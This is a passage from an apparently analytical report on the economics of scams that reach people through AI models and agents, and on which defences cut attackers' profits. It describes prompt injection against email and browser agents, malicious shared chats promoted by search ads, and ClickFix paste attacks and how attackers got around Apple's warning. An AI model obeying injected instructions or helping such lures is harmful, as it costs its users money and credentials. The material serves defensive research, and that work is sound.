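Persuasive emails show a similar pattern. Tan and colleagues tuned six sets of instructions to particular models, and none was effective on all six models. The results depended more on which model received the emails than on which model the instructions were tuned to. Choosing a resistant model may therefore matter more for a user than choosing an unusual one.

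The million users also differ in their personal context. An email about a particular payroll service is plausible only if the agent's user has an account there. If 5% of the users do, even an attack that always works on the model can deceive at most 50,000 people. Some agents would also lack permission to log in, and others would have genuine emails from the payroll service to compare with the fake one.

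Correlation also helps defenders, because a developer who discovers the attack can fix the model or block the attack for everyone at once, whereas people have to be taught to recognise a new trick one by one. If a million users' agents would have encountered the attack evenly over ten days, a fix after one day would protect 900,000 of them. The attacker can respond by sending everything in the first hour, but filters can detect a sudden flood of similar emails more easily. A smaller campaign may last longer before anyone investigates it.

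### Assistants as scam filters

An assistant that recognises a scam can prevent its user from suffering a loss. Researchers have tested several models as scam detectors, usually by showing them a mix of real scams and harmless messages.

*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models on labelling 2,742 messages as scam, clean or uncertain. Nearly half the messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, so many were hard to judge. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4 on synthetic scams, both alone and with access to a collection of labelled scams. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that follows a conversation over many messages.

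| Test | Detector | Scams caught | Harmless messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcuoglu and colleagues | The best of nine models | 92.4% | Up to 41.7%, including those labelled uncertain |
| *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* | ChatGPT-4 alone | 92.7% | 17.2% |
| The same | ChatGPT-4 with labelled scams | 94.2% | 3.5% |
| *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* | Purpose-built detector | 98.2% | 2.7% |

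False alarm rates vary far more than detection rates. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini classified 351 of 1,426 harmless messages (25%) as scams, while another commercial model misclassified 38 (2.7%). In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages, one model flagged 60.2% of harmless messages.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance because most messages are harmless. If Ruth receives 1,000 emails and ten are phishing, ChatGPT-4 with labelled scams would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 35 of the other 990, so about four in five warnings would be false. Without the labelled scams, it would flag 170 harmless emails, and Ruth would probably stop reading the warnings.

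The true rate in Ruth's inbox could be higher or lower. The conversation detector's 2.7% comes from four errors in 150 ordinary chats. According to the study, neither of its two sets of conversations measures false alarms on harmless conversations that arrive through the same channels as scams. A genuine request from a payroll service resembles phishing much more than a chat between friends does.

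An everyday assistant may also do worse than these detectors because its user has asked it to do something else. Heiding and colleagues found that models detected phishing much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. When Ruth asks what she needs to do today, she isn't asking the assistant to look for suspicious emails. Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. In tests by Topcuoglu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo caught 92% of scams when given a list of common warning signs, but only 10.5% when its instructions focused on the results of checking links.

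On one collection of romance scams, the conversation detector first flagged a scam after a median of six turns, though some took much longer. A warning at that point is useful if the scammer spends weeks building trust before asking for money. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, scams that begin with a message to a supposedly wrong number were the hardest for every model, because they depend on the victim's replies and soon depart from any standard script.

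These detection rates would still be very bad for an attacker who uses ordinary scams. An assistant that catches 94.2% of them lets 5.8% through, so the people who receive those would have to comply 17 times as often for the attacker to get the same number of victims. If 3% complied before, 52% would have to comply now. No experiment suggests that trust in an assistant raises compliance by nearly that much.

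An attacker who adapts to the assistant faces a much smaller obstacle. GPT-5.4, for example, caught only a quarter of one set of emails that Tan and colleagues designed to fool agents. If it withheld that quarter, compliance would have to rise only from 3% to 4% for the attacker to get as many victims as without the assistant. Assistants may therefore drive out careless scammers while making people more likely to trust skilled ones.

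Using a second model as a check may help less than expected. Topcuoglu and colleagues found that models with similar performance tended to agree, and no combination they tried beat the best single model. A second model that misses the same scams as the first mostly adds cost.

### What limits the scale

Even with a good hosted lure, an attacker can reach only the people who search for the product, and has to outbid other advertisers for their clicks. If 2,000 people a day search for an app and 5% of them click the malicious advertisement, the attacker gets 100 visitors a day. Reaching a million people at that rate would take about 27 years, whereas a million emails can go out in a day and cost $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each.

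Attackers can expand by advertising on more searches. Trend Micro (2026) analysed the campaign that moved from one hostname to another and then to Claude shared chats, and found that 82.8% of the traffic came from lures aimed at people looking for AI developer tools. The attackers rotated through several brand names, apparently to test which attracted the most victims. Taiwan accounted for 30.5% of the traffic, which Trend Micro attributes to deliberate targeting. When Trend Micro reported the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the shared chats.

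Attackers must also get their advertisements approved, but this isn't always difficult. Graphika's *Malicious Commands* describes a verified Google advertiser that ran around 400 advertisements for a fake version of ChatGPT's Atlas browser. Verification evidently didn't stop the scam, but it may have raised the cost if the attackers had to buy or steal a verified account and lost it afterwards.

The limited space in an assistant's answers also restricts relayed messages. Ten scammers can all email Ruth, but if she asks her assistant for a company's helpline, it will probably give her only one or two numbers. Scammers who plant false numbers for the same company therefore compete with each other and with the real number. The winner may reach nearly everyone who asks, and the others may get nothing for their work.

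Turning access into money becomes harder as an attack succeeds on more people. A gang that suddenly had a million payroll logins would not have enough money mules to use them, and selling them all at once would push down the price. A shared weakness that exposes a million people may therefore produce far fewer than a million losses. Cryptocurrency wallets are an exception because thieves can empty them without mules, which makes these wallets especially good targets for an attack that succeeds on many people at once.

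Many attackers also have little reason to change methods. Email is still the fastest and cheapest way in, according to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026). One criminal service, Tycoon2FA, generated tens of millions of phishing emails a month, and Microsoft links it to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. The service stole session tokens as victims logged in, so a second proof of identity often didn't protect them.

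If Tycoon2FA sent 30 million emails a month for two and a half years, it sent about 9,000 for each compromised organisation. At a tenth of a cent per email, that is $9 per organisation. FakeAgent would have paid $490 per infected organisation at $2 per click, or about $25 if Huntress saw only one victim in 20. Email can therefore compete on cost even if it persuades few recipients. Both estimates are rough because the volume, duration and prices are assumptions. A stolen email account may also be worth less than remote control of a computer.

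Microsoft also reports that AI raises phishing click rates from about 12% to 54%. It gives no source for these numbers, but they match the results of an experiment on 101 people by Heiding and colleagues, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence from real attacks. Microsoft calls the change a 450% increase, but it is 350%. Even a much smaller improvement in email phishing would weaken the case for switching to a more expensive route.

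Large email phishing operations can also be disrupted. In March 2026 Microsoft, working with Europol and other partners, seized 330 of Tycoon2FA's domains. Microsoft reported sustained declines in several major phishing techniques in the following quarter, partly as a result of the seizure. It also reported that attackers expanded into messages on Teams, its workplace chat service. Criminals who need an alternative to email can therefore use other channels that people already trust, without having to deceive an AI system.

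## Which defences reduce attackers' profits most for what they cost?

An attacker's income is the number of people contacted multiplied by the pass rate, the compliance rate and the cash taken per victim, so halving any one of these halves the income. A defender can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce, provided the attacker can't easily raise it again. Attackers respond in some way to most defences, as they did after the seizure of Tycoon2FA's domains.

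### Fewer visitors and higher set-up costs

Advertised lures need a search company to accept the advertisement. A top sponsored Google result for common macOS questions led to the malicious Claude artifact of February 2026, according to researchers quoted by Objective-See, which makes free security tools for Macs. Stricter checks on advertisers would stop some lures from getting visitors, but nobody knows how many, and the scammer behind the fake ChatGPT browser was a verified advertiser.

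A narrower rule might achieve more at less cost. Search companies could reject advertisements that link directly to a shared chat or public artifact, since few honest businesses need to advertise one. Attackers could still advertise their own domains, but their advertisements would no longer show a familiar address in the search results.

Faster removal of malicious pages reduces attackers' profits most when each new lure is expensive to set up. Microsoft found ClickFix kits on sale for $200 to $1,500 a month. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on a kit and an advertising account. The advertisement brings in 50 visitors an hour at $2 per click, 2% of them comply, and each victim is worth $136. The attacker earns an average of $2.72 per visitor, or 72 cents after paying for the click, which comes to $36 an hour. If the lure lasts 48 hours, the attacker makes $1,728, leaving a profit of $728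 after set-up costs. If it lasts only 24 hours, the attacker makes $864 and loses $136 after set-up costs.

In general, if a lure makes a profit *P* after set-up costs *F*, halving its lifetime leaves

(*P* + *F*) ÷ 2 − *F* = (*P* − *F*) ÷ 2

Profit therefore falls by more than half whenever there are set-up costs, and becomes a loss if it was originally smaller than those costs.

But the attacker may not have to pay the set-up costs again. The table shows the profit over the same 48 hours if the attacker replaces each lure immediately. In one case, the search company also closes the advertising account, and starting again costs another $1,000. In the other, the attacker loses only the page, and a new one costs $20.

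| Lifetime of each lure | Each replacement costs $1,000 | Each replacement costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | $728 | $728 |
| 24 hours | −$272 | $708 |
| 12 hours | −$2,272 | $668 |

Deleting pages twice as fast costs the second attacker only $20. An AI company that removes a lure should therefore also report the advertisement and the server that delivers the malware.

AI companies could also check pages before anyone complains. Few shared chats attract thousands of visitors, so a company could inspect each one when it reaches, say, 500 views. FakeAgent's artifact had 7,100 views, so recognising and removing it at 500 would have prevented about 93% of them. This would cost much less than vetting every page, though attackers could evade it by spreading their visitors over many pages.

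Attackers also try to hide from inspectors. Microsoft describes a campaign against Mac users that mass-produced its domains and later began screening visitors before showing them the lure. Screening is harder on a shared chat because everyone sees the same page, but a button on an artifact can lead to a site that screens visitors.

### Models that are harder to deceive

Developers can lower the pass rate by training models to resist injected orders and by adding safeguards around the models. Anthropic tested both on browser agents, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

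| Model | Attack success, model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut attackers' success rate by 80 to 86%, compared with 42% from replacing the worst model with the best. Anthropic still calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

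These models are now old. *The Decoder's Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's later Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, their true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

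This protection costs users little directly, but it can make a model less likely to report attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an ordinary Llama model and a version trained against injection about 4,300 emails containing injected orders, and asked them to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the orders, but the ordinary one flagged 89.8% of the attacks and the trained one only 54.6%. If a model ignores an attack without flagging it, its own user is protected but other people get no warning.

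Attackers can respond with a plausible story instead of an order, or keep trying. Willison (2026), a software developer, commented on a test in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. He accepted that training makes attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes be deceived and limit what it can do when that happens. In one design, a model plans the task from Ruth's request alone, before anything reads her email. A second model reads the email but can't use any tools, and returns only specific items such as an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the plan. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never sees it.

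The attacker can still supply a false amount or account number. The design also prevents some useful work, because the agent ignores genuine approvals that arrive by email.

A less drastic approach is to let the agent act on outside information after checking it. In Boots' experiment, the agent completed all 80 harmless tasks, including 40 that required it to take an approved action, under the same checks that cut unauthorised requests to 15%.

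The protection was uneven, though. Unauthorised requests remained at 27.5% for briefings about events, compared with 2.5% for briefings about resources. The researchers gave the agents trusted evidence, whereas a real company would have to build a system to supply it.

### Separate addresses and paste warnings

The next defences lower compliance. An AI company could move user-made pages to a separate domain whose name makes clear that users made them. Visitors would have less reason to mistake an attacker's page for the company's own, and security firms could block the whole domain without cutting customers off from the assistant. The move would take some engineering work and break a few links.

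Nobody has measured the benefit of a separate address, but it can't be larger than the advantage the trusted address gives the attacker. That advantage was worth $1,360 per thousand clicks in the earlier example, where the trusted address raised compliance from 3% to 4%. Attackers would probably go back to lookalike domains, which already bring them victims. A separate address should still work better than a disclaimer, since only 24% of the HAT-Lab participants shown a static disclaimer remembered seeing it.

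Apple now interrupts the victim later, when they paste a command into Terminal. Since macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, a Mac can block the paste and show a warning. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the alert appears for people who don't regularly use Terminal and have copied a command from a source such as a website, chat agent or email app. They can still choose "Paste Anyway". If macOS recognises known malware in the command, it blocks the command and shows a different alert.

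The alert's wording suits hosted lures well because it names chat agents among the places where scammers offer such instructions, as *MacRumors' Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS (2026)* shows. Experienced users rarely see the alert, so it inconveniences them little and they have less reason to get into the habit of dismissing it.

Apple hasn't published how many people stop when they see the alert. In the earlier advertising example, a warning that stopped half the victims would cut the profit on a $2,000 budget from $2,080 to $40. But attackers can write in their instructions that victims should expect the alert and click through it, and someone who believes the instructions come from Apple or ChatGPT may well do so.

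Attackers also quickly found a way around the alert. By 8 April, *Jamf's ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* had described a campaign that sent victims to another built-in Mac application. *Infosecurity Magazine's Atomic Stealer MacOS ClickFix Attack Bypasses Apple Security Warnings* adds that the lure was a fake Apple page about freeing up disk space. The switch suggests that the attackers expected to lose victims because of the alert, but also shows how easily they could adapt.

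Much the same happened on Windows:

- Early ClickFix lures sent victims to Windows Terminal or PowerShell. Terminal warns users who paste several lines at once, and Microsoft thinks this may have deterred enough victims to make attackers change their methods.
- Attackers then moved to the Run dialog, a small box for starting programs, which many people have never used.
- In 2026 some moved back. SecurityWeek reports a variant that used Windows Terminal to evade detection, and in August Microsoft (2026) described another that sent people to Terminal or PowerShell.

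The Windows warning only works if the user already suspects an attack, as *text/plain's Attack Techniques (2024)* points out. Windows also has Smart App Control, which blocks certain risky file types from untrusted sources when it is on. *text/plain's Smart App Control (2026)* notes that its dialog has no override. But Smart App Control checks files, and a ClickFix victim pastes text. *Tom's Guide's I put Apple's new macOS ClickFix warnings to the test* found that Apple's alert worked in a hands-on trial and called for the same protection on Windows.

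### Confirmation before payments

Asking Ruth to confirm her agent's payments helps only if she checks them before approving. In HAT-Lab, participants noticed nothing unusual three times out of four, even when alerts interrupted them.

The design of the confirmation probably matters a great deal. If the agent writes the message, the attacker may influence what Ruth reads. If the bank writes it from its own records, it can tell her that the payee is new or that the account number changed yesterday.

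Asking the user to confirm fewer payments also helps. In an invented example, suppose Ruth's agent makes 200 payments a month and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. If she has to confirm every payment, she sees one fraud every five months, among 1,000 requests, and will probably have stopped reading them by then. If she has to confirm only the ten payments a month that go to new or changed accounts, and all the frauds are among them, one request in 50 is fraudulent.

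Each approval should cover one specific action. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when a message contained several requests, agents let permission for one carry over to another in up to 65% of cases. An attacker could therefore attach a harmful request to one that Ruth would approve.

### Does staff training work?

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The best evidence on this practice comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analysed ten simulated emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a large US hospital system over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

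Employees in the training groups were 9.5% less likely to click than those in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

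The effect was small partly because many employees barely looked at the lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

A 9.5% fall in compliance hardly affects an attacker. It would reduce the earlier email campaign's victims from 30 to 27 and its profit from $2,580 to about $2,190.

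Other large studies are no more encouraging:

| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations* | Over 14,000 employees of one company | Lessons after a click didn't help, and may have made people more vulnerable |
| Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* | 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm | Neither lectures nor interactive exercises had a significant effect on clicks or reports |
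| Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | 19,341 university employees | Clicking and seeing the lesson made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely |

Rozema and Davis sent each person only one email and had a small untrained group, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the hospital's. In Hydari and colleagues' study, everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so it is hard to say whether the lesson or the click itself caused the increase. They also found that much repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. An employer might therefore do better to give the most frequent clickers stronger technical protection than more lessons.

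*Sustaining Cyber Awareness (2025)* is more favourable to training. It followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year, and the rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5% to 4.2% within six months. But this doesn't show that training caused the fall, because the later emails may have been easier to recognise. The hospital's results show how much an email's difficulty can matter. Training can also make people overconfident, according to *Content, Nudges and Incentives (2024)*.

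None of these studies tested attacks through an assistant. Training may help even less against such attacks, because hosted lures and assistants' summaries often lack the warning signs that phishing courses teach, and because technical expertise gave no visible protection in HAT-Lab.

Rules about actions might carry over to assistants better than rules about appearance. "Never paste a command from a page you found through a search" works on any website, and "phone a known number before changing bank details" works no matter who relays the request. This is a guess, since nobody has tested such rules with assistants.

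Lessons that urge people to report suspicious emails, or that appeal to emotion, look more promising. Hydari and colleagues found that pages with these lessons could largely remove the increase in later clicks, but pages that pointed out the clues in the email made the increase slightly larger.

### Making each victim worth less

Some defences leave the attacker with little or nothing even when the victim complies. An application allow-list lets a computer run only programs the employer has approved, so the malware may not start even if Ruth believes the lure and runs the command. Microsoft also advises employers to restrict PowerShell for ordinary staff and to consider blocking the Run dialog for those who don't need it.

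For a bookkeeper who never uses these tools, the restrictions have almost no drawback beyond the time it takes to set them up. They are hardest to apply to programmers, who need the tools every day, yet the campaign Trend Micro analysed showed that attackers particularly want to reach programmers.

Attackers can also use approved software to run malicious code. In the August 2026 campaign, the victim's command started a genuine, signed Windows program, which then loaded a malicious component placed beside it. An allow-list that checks only the main program could miss this, so allow-lists have to cover components too.

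Phishing-resistant login makes a fake login page nearly worthless. With a passkey or hardware security key, Ruth's device holds a separate secret for each site and uses it only at that site's real address. Neither she nor her agent has a password to type into a copy of the payroll page. Tycoon2FA passed ordinary second proofs of identity along to the real site, but an attacker can't do that with a passkey or security key login.

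Setting up passkeys takes a little time, and the employer needs a safe procedure for people who lose their devices. Attackers may target that procedure, or use an infostealer to take the session cookie after Ruth has logged in. The payroll service can limit what an attacker can do with a stolen cookie by asking for the passkey again before anyone changes bank details.

Payment delays help if someone discovers the fraud in time. If Ruth would notice half of all fraudulent payments within a day, holding payments to new accounts for a day would halve the attacker's income from those payments. But a deceived agent may not mention the payment, so the bank should notify Ruth directly. Delays are a nuisance when a genuine payment is urgent, and they don't protect cryptocurrency that leaves a wallet immediately. How much they would help is uncertain, because the simulated bank in He and colleagues'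 scams didn't delay payments.

### Fewer successes or smaller losses?

Suppose Ruth's agent controls an account with $5,000 in it, and each attack has a 10% chance of making the agent pay all of it to the attacker. An attack is then worth $500 on average. Her firm could reduce that to $50 either by getting a better model that fails only 1% of the time or by capping the amount the agent can pay at $500.

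The two differ once the attacker can retry. The table assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, all happen within a week, and go unnoticed. The third defence caps the agent's total payments for the week.

| Attempts | No new defence | Success cut to 1% | $500 cap per payment | $500 cap per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 | $3,257 | $478 | $500 | $326 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $3,170 | $4,407 | $500 |
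| 1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

The better model delays the loss, but a persistent attacker eventually gets nearly everything. The cap on single payments also fails because the attacker can collect many small ones. Only the weekly cap still limits the loss.

The table is too pessimistic about the better model, because real attempts aren't independent and someone would probably notice 100 suspicious emails.

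An attacker who tries each of 1,000 agents once expects to make $50,000 under any of the three defences. The caps still make the attack harder, because earning that much takes 100 victims and 100 transfers, compared with ten victims losing $5,000 each under the better model. The attacker therefore needs more money mules and leaves more people who could complain.

A cap of $500 a week on all payments would block the wages at Ruth's firm, which pays twelve people. The cap could instead apply to new payees and to accounts whose details have recently changed, which would also limit what the attacker could take by redirecting the wages. A cap on payments doesn't protect information, so if the agent gives away a password, the loss depends on what the password opens.

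The firm could also use both. With a 1% success rate and the weekly cap, one attempt is worth $5 to the attacker. That still exceeds the cost of an email, but if only one recipient in 100 has such an agent, each email is worth five cents before accounting for filters.

### One shared defence or many separate ones?

A weak defence that most people have can prevent more infections than a strong one that few people install. For example, if 20% of people use a security tool that stops 90% of ClickFix attacks, the tool prevents 18% of infections. If 80% of computers have the latest update, and it includes a warning that stops 40% of attacks, the warning prevents 32%.

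Apple's alert shows why the operator of a shared system may be the only one able to provide such a defence. Objective-See, which had already added ClickFix protection to one of its own tools, found that Apple built its version on an internal signal for paste events that Apple hadn't made available to other developers.

A shared defence can also use an attack on one person to protect others. In early 2025 Microsoft saw users run ClickFix commands on thousands of devices a month, even though the devices had attack-detection software. Its researchers began automatically extracting malicious domains from the commands and blocking them for customers who used its network protection. Attackers can register new domains, but each one works for a shorter time.

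Employees can provide the same kind of warning. Lain and colleagues found that a company could use staff reports to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the workload was acceptable, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. At the firm studied by Rozema and Davis, someone reported the phishing email before others fell for it in 36 to 55% of the groups they examined. If the security team acts on the first report, it can remove the email from everyone else's inbox.

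This works less well with relayed messages, because two people may receive different summaries of the same attack and each may assume their assistant made a mistake. The AI company can see the pattern if users report the answers, or if its model flags attacks instead of silently ignoring them.

Shared defences fail in other ways too:

- An attacker can buy a Mac or open an account with the same assistant and test an attack against the defence before using it on anyone.
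- One mistake affects everyone. If an AI company wrongly classifies a payroll service's emails as fraud, thousands of firms may miss a genuine deadline.
- The operator lacks local knowledge. Apple can recognise a suspicious command, but it can't tell whether Ruth's supplier really changed banks last week.

A shared defence is most useful against a single attack that reaches many people, while a check by the user or employer is better for a request that makes sense only to one firm.

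### Which defences have the best evidence?

The table ranks the defences by how well the evidence establishes their effect, whether that effect is large or small.

| Defence | Best evidence | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Trials and field studies with tens of thousands of employees | About a tenth fewer clicks at best |
| Cap on total payments | Simple arithmetic, if software enforces the cap | Limits stolen money, but not stolen information |
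| Phishing-resistant login | The way the login works | Fake login pages earn almost nothing; stolen cookies can still work |
| Injection training and safeguards | Thousands of test attacks, many by the developers themselves | Large for each attempt, smaller against retries and plausible stories |
| Acting on staff reports | Two large workplace studies | Shorter campaigns; nobody has measured the money saved |
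| Limits and checks on agents | The design itself, and one experiment on a very small model | Potentially large, with some loss of useful work |
| Paste warnings | Attackers changed their methods | Some victims stop, but the share is unknown |
| Application allow-lists | The mechanism, and advice from Microsoft | Potentially large for office staff, smaller for programmers |
| Confirmations and payment delays | Indirect evidence about how people check AI output | Depends on what the user sees and how quickly they react |
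| Faster removal and advertiser checks | Calculations with invented inputs | Large only if replacing the lure is expensive |
| Separate addresses for user-made pages | None | Unknown, but cheap to try |

Staff training has been studied better than the other defences, but its effect is among the smallest, so an employer that spends most of its security budget on it is probably making a mistake. Ruth's firm could get more for its money by requiring a passkey for the payroll account, a phone call before anyone changes bank details, and a weekly limit on payments to new accounts. It could also block command tools on computers whose users never need them. A firm of twelve people could set up these measures in perhaps a day or two, and they would work even if neither Ruth nor her assistant recognised the lie.

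## Who pays for the losses, and who could prevent them?

Ruth's firm has good reason to spend a day or two on passkeys and payment limits, because its own money is at risk. But companies that lose little when an attack succeeds control many of the other defences.

| Party | A defence it controls | What it loses if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Inspecting and removing user-made pages | Some reputation |
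| Search company | Rejecting the attacker's advertisement | Some reputation, though it earns money from each click |
| Device maker | Warning users who paste a risky command | Some reputation |
| Bank | Delaying or refusing the payment | Whatever the law makes it refund |
| User | Checking before acting | Whatever nobody refunds |

An externality is a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) gives the example of Storm's pharmacy emails, which brought in sales of $2,731. If 1% of them reached an inbox and each took two seconds of the recipient's time, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage. The spammers had no reason to care about that cost. An honest company can also create an externality by leaving out a cheap safeguard when other people bear the losses.

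### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

The least-cost avoider is whoever could prevent a loss at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for losses gives it a reason to prevent them.

Suppose someone looking for a way to free up disk space opens a malicious shared chat, runs the command it contains and loses $5,000 in cryptocurrency. The victim could have prevented the loss by checking the command, and the AI company could have prevented it by inspecting the chat, but the victim bears all of it.

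In an invented example, 1,000 shared chats each reach 500 readers, and one of them is a lure that will cost its victims $50,000 if it stays up. The AI company can inspect all 1,000 for $5 each, or $5,000, which is a tenth of the victims' loss. If each reader instead spends a minute checking, that takes about 8,300 hours, worth roughly $121,000 at $14.50 an hour, which is more than twice the loss. The search company might be able to prevent the theft for even less than the AI company if the lure depends on advertising, because a rule against advertisements for shared chats would cost it very little.

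The answer is less clear when an agent makes a mistaken purchase. Suppose Ruth asks her own agent to buy a watch, and it pays $400 to a fake shop. The agent's provider could check the shop once for all its users, and the firm that processes the shop's card payments could check it before accepting it as a customer. Ruth could also check it, but then she would be doing the work she had delegated. If the agent instead buys a watch she dislikes from an honest shop, Ruth is probably the least-cost avoider, because she could have described what she wanted in one sentence.

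### When is security advice worth following?

Herley argues that users are often right to ignore security advice. Few people fall victim to any one attack in a year, but everyone has to follow the advice every day. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day uses more time than it could save.

He applied this to the advice to read web addresses carefully. Americans lost an estimated $60 million a year to phishing, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Even someone earning the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour should therefore spend no more than 2.6 minutes a year avoiding it. If every adult online spent a minute a day reading addresses, their time would cost $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses. Banks also refunded most victims, so customers who checked addresses would mostly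 have saved the banks' money rather than their own.

The table repeats the calculation with 2025 losses, assuming that 260 million American adults are online and keeping Herley's higher value of $14.50 an hour. At that value, his own allowance for phishing would have been 1.4 minutes a year.

| Losses in 2025 | Total | Per adult | Most time worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI | $216 million | $0.83 | 3.4 minutes a year |
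| All internet crime reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | $80 | 55 seconds a day |
| Consumer Federation of America's estimate for all online scams and crimes | $148.2 billion | $570 | 6.5 minutes a day |

A minute a day would now cost about $23 billion, which is still more than 100 times the reported phishing losses but only slightly more than the losses from all reported internet crime. Herley's conclusion therefore depends heavily on which losses the advice could prevent. The phishing figure leaves out larger frauds that began with phishing. The other two loss figures are too high, because no advice prevents every crime. Advice that prevented a tenth of all reported losses would be worth about five seconds a day.

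Checking every assistant answer is much more expensive. Someone who gets ten answers a day and spends a minute checking each would use 61 hours a year, worth $882. That exceeds the $570 in the bottom row, so checking would cost more than it saved even if it stopped every online crime in the country. It would also use up much of the time the assistant saves.

Unlike reading web addresses, checking an answer also catches the assistant's ordinary mistakes, and people can limit their checks to answers that could cost them a lot. A one-minute check takes 24 cents' worth of time at Herley's rate. If a false helpline number costs the caller $768, the amount the cruise passenger agreed to pay, checking a number is worthwhile if more than about one in 3,200 is false. Checking one phone number, payment request or command a month would cost each person $2.90 a year, or about $750 million across 260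 million adults. The advice would therefore pay for itself by preventing 3.6% of the losses reported to the FBI.

People also differ widely from these averages. Ruth can lose her firm's payroll for a month, so she should spend far more time checking than someone whose assistant only suggests recipes.

### Refunds in the UK

The UK has gone furthest in moving losses from victims to payment firms. Its rules cover authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund most such payments, usually within five business days. The firm that received the money covers half the refund, which gives receiving firms a reason to look for money mules among their customers.

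Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the limits on refunds. Firms need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, may deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. The rules exclude international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. They cover individuals, charities and microenterprises, which usually means businesses with fewer than ten staff, so Ruth's firm of twelve would probably not be covered.

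The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the policy's first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in claims that firms judged to be within the rules. Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in that group. Frontier Economics included the other claims and found that refunds rose from 54% of losses before the policy to 65% afterwards.

The rules also seem to have reduced fraud. Comparable losses fell by £73 million a year, or about a fifth. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Unusually high rates tend to fall somewhat anyway, and the evaluation had no control group. But firms told the evaluators that the refund rule had motivated or accelerated their investment in fraud prevention.

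Before these results came out, a fraud specialist told Payment Expert (2026) that the UK had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The fall in losses is evidence against this, but the net benefit may be small. Frontier Economics estimates that the policy costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Losses on international payments rose by £39 million over the same period. If the policy caused all of that increase, and if frauds not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These estimates are too low if fraud would have grown without the policy.

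### New EU rules on banks and platforms

The EU has agreed on new payment rules that make online platforms pay for losses in some cases. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and a European Parliament committee approved the texts in May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026).

The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes rules that treat a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it, and that make the payment firm bear the full loss. The firm must also refund customers tricked by a scammer posing as its employee, provided they report the fraud to the police. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it must compensate the firms that refunded the victims.

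Anthropic would probably have owed nothing under this rule in the FakeAgent case, because it removed the artifact quickly and a platform becomes liable only if it fails to act on a report. The rule gives companies a reason to respond to reports but little reason to look for lures themselves. It also applies only when a payment firm has refunded someone, which excludes most cryptocurrency thefts. A false phone number in an assistant's answer may not count as content on a platform.

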